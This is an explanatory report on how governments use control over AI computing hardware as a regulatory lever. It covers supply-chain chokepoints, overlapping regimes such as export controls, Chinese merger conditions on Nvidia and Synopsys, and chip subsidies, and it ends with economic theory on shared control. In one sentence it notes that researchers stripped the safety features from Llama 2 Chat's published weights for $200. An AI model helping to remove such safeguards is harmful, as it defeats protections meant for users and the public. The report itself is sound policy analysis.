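# Shared regulatory levers in the AI supply chain: how several regimes use control over computing hardware

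## What is a regulatory lever, and how are AI chips made?

A regulatory lever is a point in a supply chain where an authority can permit, block, tax or monitor something and so change what happens further along. Car registration is a familiar example. Nobody can legally drive without number plates, so several public bodies use registration to enforce their own rules: the transport ministry withholds it from cars that fail inspection, the treasury collects a yearly tax, the police trace stolen vehicles, and a city keeps old diesels out of its centre. Each of them works within a regime, which is a set of rules with its own aim, legal basis and authority. A lever that two or more regimes use at the same time is a shared lever, whether or not the authorities coordinate, and often they don't. If the treasury doubles the tax and some drivers stop registering their cars, an unintended effect is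 that the police lose track of those cars.

The hardware for advanced AI offers levers of this sort because developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of specialised processors at once, and few companies can make those processors or the machines used to produce them. Governments now act on this hardware for reasons including national security, trade, competition, revenue and AI safety. They are trying to influence compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, measured in operations or in chips over time. The AI value chain is the sequence from raw materials and chipmaking tools through chips and data centres to trained models and their use.

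Some stages of that chain are chokepoints, meaning that they have so few suppliers, and those suppliers take so long to replace, that control of the stage affects everything downstream. Both conditions matter, because a sole supplier that customers could replace within a few months would give a government very little leverage.

### From refined materials to the data centre

An AI chip, such as the Nvidia H200, is a high-end data-centre processor built for AI work. It starts as very pure silicon, which specialist firms grow into crystals and slice into thin discs called wafers. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, lead the wafer business. Chipmakers also need high-purity gases, light-sensitive coatings and some minor metals. China refines most of the world's gallium, one of those metals.

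Engineers need software to design a chip before a factory can make it. A flagship chip holds 50 to 200 billion transistors, and a factory imposes more than 25,000 design rules at the 3-nanometre generation, according to Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*. (The nanometre figures are labels for generations, with smaller numbers being newer, and no longer match the size of anything on the chip.) Engineers write a description of what the chip should do. One program turns the description into logic gates, another arranges the gates and routes the wires between them, and others check timing, power and compliance with the factory's rules. As of May 2026, three suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, held over 85% of the market for this software. Replacing a program is slow because the team must rerun all the later steps, and because factories specify which checking programs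 their customers use. Teams also have good reason to avoid unproven tools, since a design error that reaches a leading-edge chip costs $50–100 million and sets the project back six to twelve months.

Nvidia dominates AI chip design but owns no factories. Its chips supply more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026), a January summary of estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres, account for most of the rest. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the most developed argument for treating compute as a lever, gives Nvidia a share of over 90%. That figure covers only the market for data-centre graphics processors, which excludes Google's chips, so the difference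 between the two figures does not show that Nvidia's share fell.

The factory then needs machines that print circuit patterns onto wafers, a process called lithography. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only producer of EUV equipment (Asia Business Daily, October 2025). EUV took decades and billions of dollars to develop. ASML sold only 17 EUV systems in the third quarter of 2026, and its order books for 2027 and 2028 are almost full (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026, *Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében*). The company had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*), but says this will fall short of demand (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*). Some analysts think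 older lithography could still produce high-end chips, though considerably less efficiently, so control over EUV equipment may not completely prevent their production. Other machines deposit, etch and inspect the layers of the chip, and their main suppliers are Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

Fabrication, the making of the chip, happens at a foundry, which manufactures chips for other firms to sell. Taiwan's TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). These shares cover all contract chipmaking, including cheap chips for televisions, so they probably understate TSMC's share of AI processor manufacturing. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, defines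 the market more widely to include companies that make their own designs, and expects TSMC to have 44% of it in 2026.

TSMC has rivals at the frontier. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), Intel and Samsung both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. But a chip designed to one factory's rules has to be redesigned for another's, so customers couldn't easily switch when TSMC's lines for 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre chips were fully booked in the spring.

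AI chips sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) because a fast processor is of little use if data reach it slowly. S&P Global (2026) describes HBM as a premium form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to rounded figures in Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). Their order can change quickly. Samsung had 21% one quarter earlier, as Jie (2026) reported in *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix*. Entering the market looks much harder. The Chinese memory maker CXMT had 10% of the whole DRAM market in the second quarter, but Counterpoint lists no HBM share for it.

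Packaging joins the processor and its memory stacks on a common base. TSMC also leads in this step, with a process it calls CoWoS. Zeng reported in March 2026 that TSMC had raised its monthly capacity target to 125,000 wafers. According to SemiMedia, the packaging firms ASE and SPIL take overflow orders for AI chips, so packaging is a weaker chokepoint than lithography.

Manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta, Dell and Supermicro then mount the packaged chips in servers, often eight or more to a machine, along with networking and cooling equipment. Enough firms can do this work that a government would struggle to control access to AI chips through any one of them.

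The servers end up in data centres, where ownership is again concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), though that figure leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies.

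### Why compute is easier to govern than data or code

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because a concentrated supply chain produces it. They rate the other ingredients of AI, and the trained model itself, on the same four properties. In practice, a trained model is its weights, the numbers learned in training.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Trained model |
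|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | High |

These ratings are the authors' judgements and not measurements, but newer evidence mostly supports the first column.

Large concentrations of computing hardware are easier to detect than data or model weights. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that its computing fleet grew from about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. The substations and cooling plant needed for such a load are hard to hide, whereas a stolen dataset or a set of weights fits on a few disks and can't be seen by satellite. Satellite images don't show what the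 computers are doing, however, and most large data centres host ordinary computing, so a regulator who wants to know about AI training also needs the operator's records.

Chips are excludable because they are physical. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect it, and while one customer is using its processing power, nobody else can use the same power. Ideas lack these physical limits, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Model weights fall in between, since a company can keep them secret but can't make them secret again once they leak or it publishes them. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 Chat model after investing in safety testing, and researchers then removed the safety features with one processor and $200.

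Compute is also easy to count, at least for the people who own it. Epoch AI converts different chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent, by dividing the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform by the figure for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page warns that real performance can differ from paper specifications. Outsiders also have to estimate how many chips there are, because companies don't consistently disclose sales. Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI's compute in December 2025 is wide, from about 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents. This uncertainty seems a better argument for mandatory reporting than against the claim that compute is easy to count, since the owners know the true number. Even the owner of a trained model can't measure its capability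 in the same way, because there is no agreed unit for it.

Concentration strengthens the other three properties. A government that wants to count chips or withhold them can start with a handful of companies, which can't expand supply quickly in response. Data are not concentrated in this way because they come from everywhere. Trained models score high in the table, presumably because so few organisations can build one at the frontier, but that lasts only until somebody copies the weights. Concentration is also the property that events can most easily change, since it depends on who happens to be ahead in a few industries.

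The four properties make compute a useful lever only for models that need a lot of computation. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, around a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed. A dangerous model trained with that little compute would escape any hardware rule that left ordinary computing alone. Algorithms also improve, so developers need fewer operations each year to reach a given level of ability. Sastry and colleagues reply that whoever has the most compute will still produce the most capable models, so long as adding compute keeps improving them. This argument supports using compute to regulate the most capable models, but gives little support for using it to regulate weaker ones.

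### Seeing, allocating and enforcing

An authority that controls a stage of the chain can use that control in three ways. The first is visibility, which means finding out who is building what. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the US government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and about the location and size of very large computing clusters. These reporting duties did not stop anyone from training a model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

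Allocation changes who gets compute and how much. Governments can subsidize access. The US National AI Research Resource, for instance, exists to give academics computing power they could not otherwise afford. Governments can also deny access, as when export controls keep chips from particular countries.

Enforcement uses compute to make people follow a rule. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a developer planning a large deployment might have to submit audit results before a cloud company grants it access, and that the company could cut off access if a violation were discovered. They acknowledge that the categories overlap, since withholding chips from a rule-breaker uses allocation to enforce a rule. The distinction is still useful for shared levers because two authorities may use the same stage of the supply chain for different purposes. Refusing sales gives some chip buyers a reason to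 hide, while an authority that only monitors buyers needs them to stay visible.

Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, who made this case in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, warn in a summary of the paper that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian regimes. They add that "some things are better ungoverned." They worry that records of who computes what would attract spies, that companies might capture the regulator, and that the wrong people could gain control of an off-switch built into chips. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and the summary describes suspicion of bias on that account as "healthy".

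Their main safeguard is to exclude small-scale and non-AI computing from regulation. On the paper's estimate, data-centre AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips made in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule limited to them would affect almost no personal computers. This exclusion may not last, though. They concede that someone could in principle link many gaming processors to train a model. A regulator who wanted to stop that would have to start looking at consumer hardware.

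## Which stages of the AI supply chain do several regulators use at once?

A stage of the AI supply chain counts here as a shared lever only if decisions under at least two regimes change the output or sales of the same firm. Power over a stage isn't enough, because several authorities have power over almost every stage. For example, a fire inspector and an export licensing officer can each stop a chip factory's deliveries, but the inspector's decisions rarely change how many chips the factory sells in a year. Open investigations and draft laws also fail this test, as do two rules that affect different firms at the same stage.

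| Stage | Authorities and legal basis | Aims | Shared lever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and process chemicals | China's commerce ministry (export control); EU (chemicals law, with a PFAS restriction proposed) | Security; health and environment | Not yet |
| Chip-design software | US Bureau of Industry and Security, BIS (export control); Chinese, EU and UK competition authorities (merger law) | Security; competition | Yes, for Synopsys |
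| Lithography and other tools | Dutch government and BIS (export control) | Security | Yes, for ASML |
| AI chip design and sale | BIS (export licences); US customs (Section 232 tariff); Chinese government (merger conditions, limits on purchases); US and French competition authorities (inquiries) | Security; revenue; industrial policy; competition | Yes, for Nvidia |
| Fabrication | BIS (export control); US Commerce Department (CHIPS Act grants); EU (Chips Act) | Security; industrial policy | Yes, for TSMC and Samsung |
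| High-bandwidth memory | BIS (export control); US Commerce Department (CHIPS Act grants) | Security; industrial policy | Yes, for SK hynix |
| Data centres | Electricity and planning authorities; BIS (licence conditions) | Grid reliability, environment; security | Yes, for operators of large clusters |
| Trained models | European Commission (AI Act duties above a compute threshold); US Justice Department (merger review) | AI safety; competition | Not yet |

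Some of these entries are close calls. ASML qualifies only if Dutch and American export controls count as two regimes. They have separate laws and officials, but both governments want much the same thing. BIS and the office that awards chip subsidies belong to the same department, but they count separately because they work under different statutes with different aims. Materials do not qualify because China's export licences affect sellers of metals such as gallium, but the European chemicals proposal has not yet changed any producer's output.

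Export control appears in most rows, so the other regimes matter chiefly for what they do to companies that already need export licences.

### Merger control as a guarantee of supply

Competition authorities can block a large merger or approve it on conditions. They claim this power over mergers that affect their own market, wherever the companies are based. When Nvidia agreed to buy Mellanox, an Israeli company that makes networking technology that lets thousands of processors work together, China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) could rule on the deal because Mellanox had customers in China.

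SAMR approved Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox in April 2020 after a year-long investigation, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020). The investigation dealt largely with conglomerate effects, the harm a merged company can do by tying together products that don't compete with each other. Many observers had expected it to take longer. In 2018, Qualcomm, another American chip designer, gave up its attempt to buy NXP after about 18 months of Chinese review.

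China's approval of Nvidia's Mellanox deal came with seven conditions, two of them confidential. The five public ones cover bundling, supply, interoperability, open-source software and information protection, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026). *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China’s Mellanox approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia had to keep supplying Chinese customers on fair and equal terms and keep its products compatible with rival hardware.

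Another promise became public in December 2026, when Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified before two committees of the US House of Representatives. He said Nvidia had agreed not to move key Mellanox technology to the United States after SAMR threatened to block the deal, according to Associated Press' *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026). Chinese officials, he said, did not want Nvidia to "turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology", because Chinese customers might then lose access to it. SAMR had in effect used a merger approval to keep a product further from another country's export controls. It is less clear how much protection China gained, because keeping a product in Israel does not by itself put it beyond US export controls. Under the foreign direct product rule, the US can also control goods made abroad with certain American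 technology or tools.

CBS News' *Inside Nvidia's "secret agreement" with Beijing, hidden from the U.S* (2026) uses Chinese corporate and government filings to support a larger claim, that the agreement helped state-controlled companies get round US export controls and buy thousands of chips. The Jerusalem Post's *'Secret' Nvidia-China deal for Mellanox reportedly included thousands of GPUs* summarises the same investigation and mentions a binding duty to keep supplying Nvidia's processors to China. But the conditions SAMR published in 2020 included a duty to supply, and a promise to SAMR couldn't by itself make an export legal under US law. Teter's testimony supports the narrower point about where the technology stays. The committee chairmen published it in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026). They are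 also calling for stronger export controls, so his own words are better evidence than their summary.

The public conditions have caused Nvidia more legal trouble. US export rules forbid it to sell its best chips in China without a licence, so it designed weaker ones for that market. SAMR opened an investigation in December 2024 and published a preliminary finding on 15 September 2025. Nvidia reported in its August 2026 quarterly filing that SAMR had found that offering degraded products discriminated unfairly against Chinese customers and so violated the Mellanox terms. If that finding stands, Nvidia can lawfully serve China's data centres only through the licences Washington grants. Selling weaker chips would break its promise of equal treatment, selling the best ones without a licence would break US law, and leaving the market would arguably break its duty to supply.

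SAMR has not published a final decision. It could fine Nvidia or issue orders about its networking business. Nvidia has been able to request an end to the conditions since April 2026, but Stan notes that they bind the company until SAMR formally removes them. The conditions have had little measurable effect on chip supply so far, because US licensing and Chinese limits on purchases had already shut Nvidia out of most of China's data-centre market. Those two restrictions alone would be enough for Nvidia to meet the test for a shared lever.

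### The same method applied to design software

Synopsys is a clearer example of two regimes changing one company's sales. It is one of the three suppliers that dominate chip-design software, and in 2025 it needed SAMR's approval to buy Ansys, which makes engineering simulation software, for $35 billion. Both companies are American, and the deal fell below the size at which Chinese law requires companies to notify SAMR. *SAMR Issues Three Conditional Clearances after Year-long Hiatus*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, explains that SAMR used its power to call in the deal anyway. SAMR found combined market shares of up to 70–75% and took just over twelve months to decide.

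China's approval of the Synopsys-Ansys merger on 14 July 2025 carried eight conditions, according to Caixin Global's *China Approves Synopsys-Ansys Merger With Eight Conditions Amid Post-Sanctions Rebound* (2025). Two required the sale of Synopsys's optical and photonic simulation tools and of an Ansys program that analyses how much power a chip uses. EU and UK authorities had required much the same. Synopsys (2025) said in October 2025 that it had all the approvals needed to sell these businesses to Keysight Technologies, and that the sales were not material to its finances.

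The behavioural conditions matter more for chip supply, and they last at least ten years. Synopsys must honour its existing contracts, keep supplying design software to Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and keep its tools compatible with those of other suppliers. It can't refuse a customer's request to renew a contract, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Synopsys Set to Close $35 Billion Ansys Deal After China’s Nod* (2025). SAMR kept one condition entirely secret.

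The US had restricted the same sales only weeks earlier. Verdict reports that the US lifted restrictions on design software and that Synopsys and Cadence then resumed supply, so Bloomberg Tax's statement that Washington "briefly considered" limiting Synopsys's business with Chinese clients seems too weak. The order of events suggests, but doesn't prove, that China waited for the US to lift its restrictions before approving the merger. If the US restricts design software again before July 2035, Synopsys could end up in Nvidia's position, with one government forbidding sales that the company has promised another government it will make.

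These conditions may have less to do with chips than they seem to, because SAMR appears to use merger control quite generally to secure imports that China depends on, including design software. In June 2025 it approved a merger of two grain traders, Bunge and Viterra, and made them guarantee supplies of soybeans, barley and rapeseed to Chinese customers for at least five years. That decision also contained secret conditions. Experts told CBS that the secrecy of the Mellanox terms was unusual, but SAMR kept some conditions confidential in two of the three conditional approvals it gave that summer.

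### Antitrust inquiries in the United States and Europe

Western competition authorities are investigating Nvidia for a different reason, its power over customers and rivals. The US Justice Department is reviewing Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while a years-long investigation of Nvidia's broader practices continues, according to *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026). The news outlet Semafor reported three Justice Department cases that may concern Nvidia, one of them about antitrust (relayed in Seyfferth, 2026, *Semafor*).

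Nvidia licensed technology from Groq, a designer of chips for running finished models, and hired Groq's leaders instead of buying the company. This arrangement can avoid an ordinary merger review. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia tried to avoid antitrust review, according to the Chinese newspaper 证券时报's *美国司法部正在调查英伟达公司是否试图规避反垄断审查*. *Letter from Senators Warren, Blumenthal to Nvidia on Groq Deal* argues that Nvidia's dominance effectively lets it decide which companies can compete in AI.

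In France, the competition authority is asking whether gaming processors and data-centre processors are separate product categories. US export rules treat chips marketed for data centres more strictly than gaming chips. Nvidia warns that the inquiry may affect export controls on gaming products sold in France and the rest of Europe. A French finding wouldn't bind the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), so it would affect those controls only if BIS chose to follow it.

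None of these inquiries has yet produced an order that changes Nvidia's sales. If one did, it could work against export control. Competition authorities generally want more suppliers and easier switching between them, whereas a government that restricts chips benefits when buyers have no alternative supplier. A remedy that helped American rivals would give BIS more companies to supervise, all still within its jurisdiction, but one that helped suppliers outside US control would reduce its leverage.

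### Subsidies with conditions, and the state as shareholder

Governments also influence chip production by subsidizing it. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in incentives for factories in the United States. A company that accepts a grant must agree not to materially expand its chipmaking in China or other "countries of concern" for ten years, with exceptions for older types of chip. Under the Commerce Department's 2023 rule, raising the capacity of an existing advanced plant by more than 5% counts as a material expansion, and the department can take back the whole grant if a company breaks the agreement.

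TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix all accepted grants, and all three run factories in China. They also need American permission to bring certain tools into those factories. The two regimes reinforce each other because export controls limit the machines, while the grant agreements limit the space and capacity a company may add. Unlike export controls, the grant conditions apply only to companies that accept them. TSMC's award of up to $6.6 billion was about a tenth of what it then planned to spend in Arizona, and a firm with that much of its own money could refuse a grant if the conditions became too burdensome. The two regimes probably have little direct effect on AI processors, because the three companies' Chinese plants don't make the leading ones.

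In August 2025 the US government bought 9.9% of Intel for $8.9 billion, according to Intel's announcement. Of that, $5.7 billion came from CHIPS Act grants that it had not yet paid out and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can also buy another 5%, but only if Intel's share of its factory business falls below 51%. This makes it expensive for Intel to sell its factories, although no regulation forbids the sale.

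Intel's revised grant agreement dropped its construction milestones but kept limits on expansion in certain countries. The government gave up some control over how fast Intel builds and gained a share in its profits. The shareholding creates a conflict of interest, because the government also licenses exports by Intel and its competitors. There is no evidence so far that the shareholding itself has changed how many chips Intel makes, so it doesn't pass the test on its own.

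The EU Chips Act, in force since September 2023, allows member states to subsidise factories of a kind that Europe lacks. The EU wants 20% of world chip production by 2030. In return for support, factories must prioritise orders for critical sectors if the EU declares a supply crisis. This would be a strong power over a factory that made AI chips. But the largest project so far, TSMC's joint venture in Dresden, is for older generations of chips used in cars and industrial equipment. Germany is contributing €5 billion to it. The act has given Europe influence over part of TSMC's output, but hardly any over the processors that train AI models.

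### Chemical law and the cost of self-sufficiency

Chipmaking depends on PFAS, a family of fluorine compounds that barely break down in nature. Factories use them in light-sensitive coatings, etching gases and coolants, and in pipes and seals that must withstand harsh chemicals. In January 2023, Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden proposed that the EU use REACH, its chemicals regulation, to restrict the whole family of more than 10,000 substances.

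The original proposal included an option to give chipmakers about 13.5 years to find substitutes for PFAS. The European Chemicals Agency published a revised version in August 2025, which adds an option to let the industry keep using PFAS if it controls emissions. The European Commission and the member states still have to agree before the proposal becomes law. Few AI chips are made in Europe, so the bigger supply risk is to chipmaking equipment. ASML assembles its lithography machines in the Netherlands, and a ban that doesn't exempt PFAS parts could disrupt the world's only source of EUV equipment.

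Regulators also lack information about the chemicals the factories use. *Hardware is an AI Ethics Problem* (Arnez-Jordan, Ullstein and colleagues, 2026) cites 2020 research that found at least one trade-secret ingredient in a third of the chemical products in the chip workplaces surveyed. Only 29% of the chemical constituents had an occupational exposure limit. A chemicals agency can hardly judge whether an undisclosed ingredient has a substitute.

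Environmental rules can act on chips more directly. A Chinese government agency has endorsed standards for how much computing a processor must deliver per watt, and relative to its memory bandwidth, in new and renovated data centres. Nvidia says that China could apply these standards in a way that excludes its products even if the US relaxed its export controls. An energy-saving rule would then have the same effect on those products as an import ban. The standards have no visible effect at present because Nvidia sells so little to Chinese data centres.

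Arnez-Jordan and colleagues argue that the conflict between environmental and industrial aims extends beyond any single law. They held a two-day workshop in Europe in early 2025 with 18 experts, nine from industry, five from universities and four from policy. Participants listed risks in the chip supply chain, imagined better futures and proposed measures to reach them. Four researchers then coded the answers and looked for problems that made others worse. They concluded that national self-sufficiency "systematically" undermines sustainability. In their view, building separate factories in each region multiplies the industry's water use, energy use and PFAS emissions, and the industry loses the benefits of scale and specialisation.

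This is plausible, but the workshop took no measurements. Most participants came from Germany and the surrounding region, and the researchers describe the conflict as their own synthesis of what participants wrote. Their argument also needs to distinguish moving production from adding to it. Two factories that each make half as many chips don't necessarily use twice as much water as one large factory. The extra burden comes from building and equipping both, running them below capacity, and any loss of efficiency at a smaller scale. Production could even become cleaner if it moved somewhere with low-carbon electricity and stricter waste rules. To settle the question, someone would have to compare total emissions per working chip with and without the duplicated plants.

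The participants proposed that regions specialise and depend on one another, and that devices carry a traffic-light label showing the emissions from making them. Governments created subsidy programmes such as the two chips acts because they had come to distrust that kind of dependence. The EU is paying for new chip factories while considering restrictions on chemicals that those factories need.

### How to measure the strength of a chokepoint

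How well each of these regimes works depends on the stage it acts on. People usually judge a stage by companies' market shares, which are easy to find but can mislead, partly because they depend on how the market is defined. Warren and Blumenthal support their case by noting that AMD, Nvidia's main rival in graphics processors, had 7% of the market for PC graphics chips, down from 12% in early 2024. That figure has little relevance to AI, since companies train large models in data centres, not on PCs.

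Share also leaves out time. A rough formula shows why this matters. Suppose a government cuts off a supplier that provides a fraction *s* of some essential part. Customers hold enough stock to cover *K* months of that supplier's deliveries, and they need *T* months before a replacement arrives. If *T* is longer than *K*, the loss is roughly

*s* × (*T* − *K*)

months of normal output. If *T* is shorter, customers lose nothing.

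Take a supplier with 80% of a market whose customers have six months of stock and can replace it in four. Cutting it off does no damage at all, whereas losing a supplier with only 20% costs customers 2.4 months of output if they have one month of stock and need thirteen to replace it. (These numbers are invented, and the formula ignores partial replacement and higher prices.)

*T* has several parts. Customers may have to redesign their product, which makes both design software and foundries hard to replace. They then have to qualify the new supplier by running test batches until they trust that its parts work reliably. The new supplier may also need to build capacity. If these steps can run at the same time, *T* is the length of the longest one. Otherwise, it is the sum of the delays.

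Samsung's quick gain on SK hynix in high-bandwidth memory in 2026 suggests that customers can shift orders between approved suppliers that have spare capacity, so SK hynix alone has less leverage than its half of the market implies. The three suppliers together have a great deal of leverage, because a new competitor would have to develop the product, qualify it and build production lines. A government that wants to use this stage as a lever therefore needs influence over both the South Korean and American companies.

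Although a buyer's stock of chips delays the harm from a restriction, stock that the seller can no longer sell adds to the restriction's cost to the country that imposes it. When the US began to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it no longer expected to sell.

Competition authorities already look beyond market share. Bunge and Viterra together had only 20–25% of China's imported soybean market, but SAMR still imposed supply guarantees because China relies heavily on imports. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that the European Commission has named switching costs and access to compute as possible sources of lock-in. He adds that smaller models and rented computing power help new firms enter the AI market but leave them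 dependent on advanced chips.

By these measures, EUV lithography is the strongest chokepoint in the chain, because ASML is the only supplier and can't expand quickly.

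## What does theory predict when several authorities control one input?

More than one authority acts on most stages of the AI supply chain. Economists and political scientists studied such arrangements long before AI chips existed. Some of their results imply that a second authority makes control more reliable, others that it wastes money or blocks useful trade. The effect depends largely on what the authorities want and on whether a buyer needs permission from all of them or only one.

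### One quota and two aims

Most economic models start with a policy and predict its results. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, Tinbergen (1952) starts with the results a government wants, its targets, and solves for the policies that would produce them, its instruments. The number of equations has to match the number of unknowns, or the policy is either contradictory or indeterminate. The usual summary, Tinbergen's rule, is that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as targets.

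Suppose a government's only instrument is a yearly quota of export licences for AI chips to a rival country. (The numbers are invented.) The rival already has 400,000 chips, and the security ministry will let it have at most 600,000, so the ministry wants a quota of no more than 200,000. The trade ministry wants export earnings of $10 billion, which takes 500,000 licences at $20,000 a chip, so no quota satisfies both ministries.

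A second instrument can solve the problem. If the government keeps the quota at 200,000 and offers cheap loans that lead allied countries to buy another 300,000 chips, it meets both targets. But the second instrument has to do something different from the first. Two ministries that each set a quota on the same exports still have only one instrument, because the lower quota determines how many chips leave the country.

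The rule is strictly about exact targets, and real aims are often looser. If the trade ministry needed only $3 billion, any quota between 150,000 and 200,000 would satisfy everyone. Where the aims really do clash, a government can compromise. The economist Henri Theil replaced fixed targets with a penalty for missing them. If the penalty grows with the square of each miss, and the security ministry's aim has weight *w*, the best quota is

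200,000 × *w* + 500,000 × (1 − *w*).

With equal weights, that gives 350,000, which satisfies neither ministry but is not very far from either one's target. But somebody has to choose *w*, which a prime minister can do for two ministries but nobody can do for two rival governments.

### Separate charges on the same good

An authority may also want money from a lever. In *Researches into the Mathematical Principles of the Theory of Wealth* (1838), the French economist Cournot imagined one monopolist selling copper and another selling zinc to brass makers, who need both. He proved that brass costs more when the two monopolists set their prices separately than when they merge, and that the price rises further with each extra monopolist. Such a merger benefits customers as well as sellers, unlike a merger between competitors.

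Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, applied the same mathematics to permits. In their example, drivers need a green permit from one person and a red permit from another to use a car park. They call this an anticommons. The car park stands partly empty because too many people have a right to exclude others, whereas a commons, such as an open pasture, wears out because too many people have a right to use it.

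Suppose the number of chips sold is 100 minus the total charge per chip, and production costs nothing. A single authority that charges *p* raises *p* × (100 − *p*), which is highest at a charge of 50, when 50 chips are sold and the authority raises 2,500. Two authorities could split that revenue by charging 25 each, but each has a reason to charge more. If the first charges 26, sales fall to 49 and its own revenue rises from 1,250 to 1,274. The second authority's revenue falls from 1,250 to 1,225, but the first has no reason to take that loss into account.

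Each authority's best charge is 50 minus half of what the other charges. The only pair of charges that neither wants to change is 33.3 each. With *n* authorities, each charges 100/(*n* + 1).

| Authorities | Charge by each | Total charge | Sales | Joint revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 2,222 |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 25 | 1,875 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 90.9 | 9.1 | 826 |

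Buyers lose more than the authorities do. The difference between what the chips are worth to buyers and what they pay falls from 1,250 under one authority to 556 under two.

Buchanan and Yoon treat the single owner's charge as efficient, which makes sense for a car park because each extra car makes parking worse for the others. Chips don't get crowded in this way, so in a market without security risks even the single charge of 50 would be too high. *The Tragedy of the Anticommons in Knowledge* (2015) calls their model incorrect on its own economic terms. It also argues that an anticommons in physical objects isn't always tragic, unlike one in knowledge. Cournot's narrower result, that separate charges raise less money than a joint one, holds despite both objections.

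The prediction assumes that the authorities want revenue, act separately and can't make a deal. Buchanan and Yoon admit that officials who issue permits often want something else, may refuse only with cause, and may not respond to offers of compensation. An export control officer who refuses a licence usually wants sales to fall, so a second government's charge helps achieve that aim.

### A second inspector or a second veto

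In a 1969 essay, the political scientist Martin Landau disputed the long-held view among administrative reformers that giving two agencies the same job is wasteful. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes the essay at length. Landau borrowed a theorem from the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that a system of unreliable parts can be more reliable than any one of them if it has enough spares. Reliability improves much faster than the number of spares.

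If two inspectors each catch half of all violations and work independently, the second catches half of what the first missed, so together they catch 75%. A third such inspector brings the total to 87.5%.

Overlap also helps authorities estimate how much they are missing. In a passage quoted by Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), Landau argued that an organisation with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors. Suppose two inspectors each find 50 violations, and 25 of them are the same. The first inspector has found half of the second's cases, which suggests that each catches about half and that there are about 100 violations in all. This estimate requires two sets of findings, so a lone inspector could not make it.

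Landau and Chisholm (1988), in *The arrogance of optimism*, warn that drives for efficiency remove this protection. Their examples include Chrysler, which built an assembly line that kept no stock of parts. A strike soon afterwards idled 21,000 workers at plants that weren't on strike. They accept that spending on reliability has an optimal level, so they aren't arguing for as many inspectors as possible.

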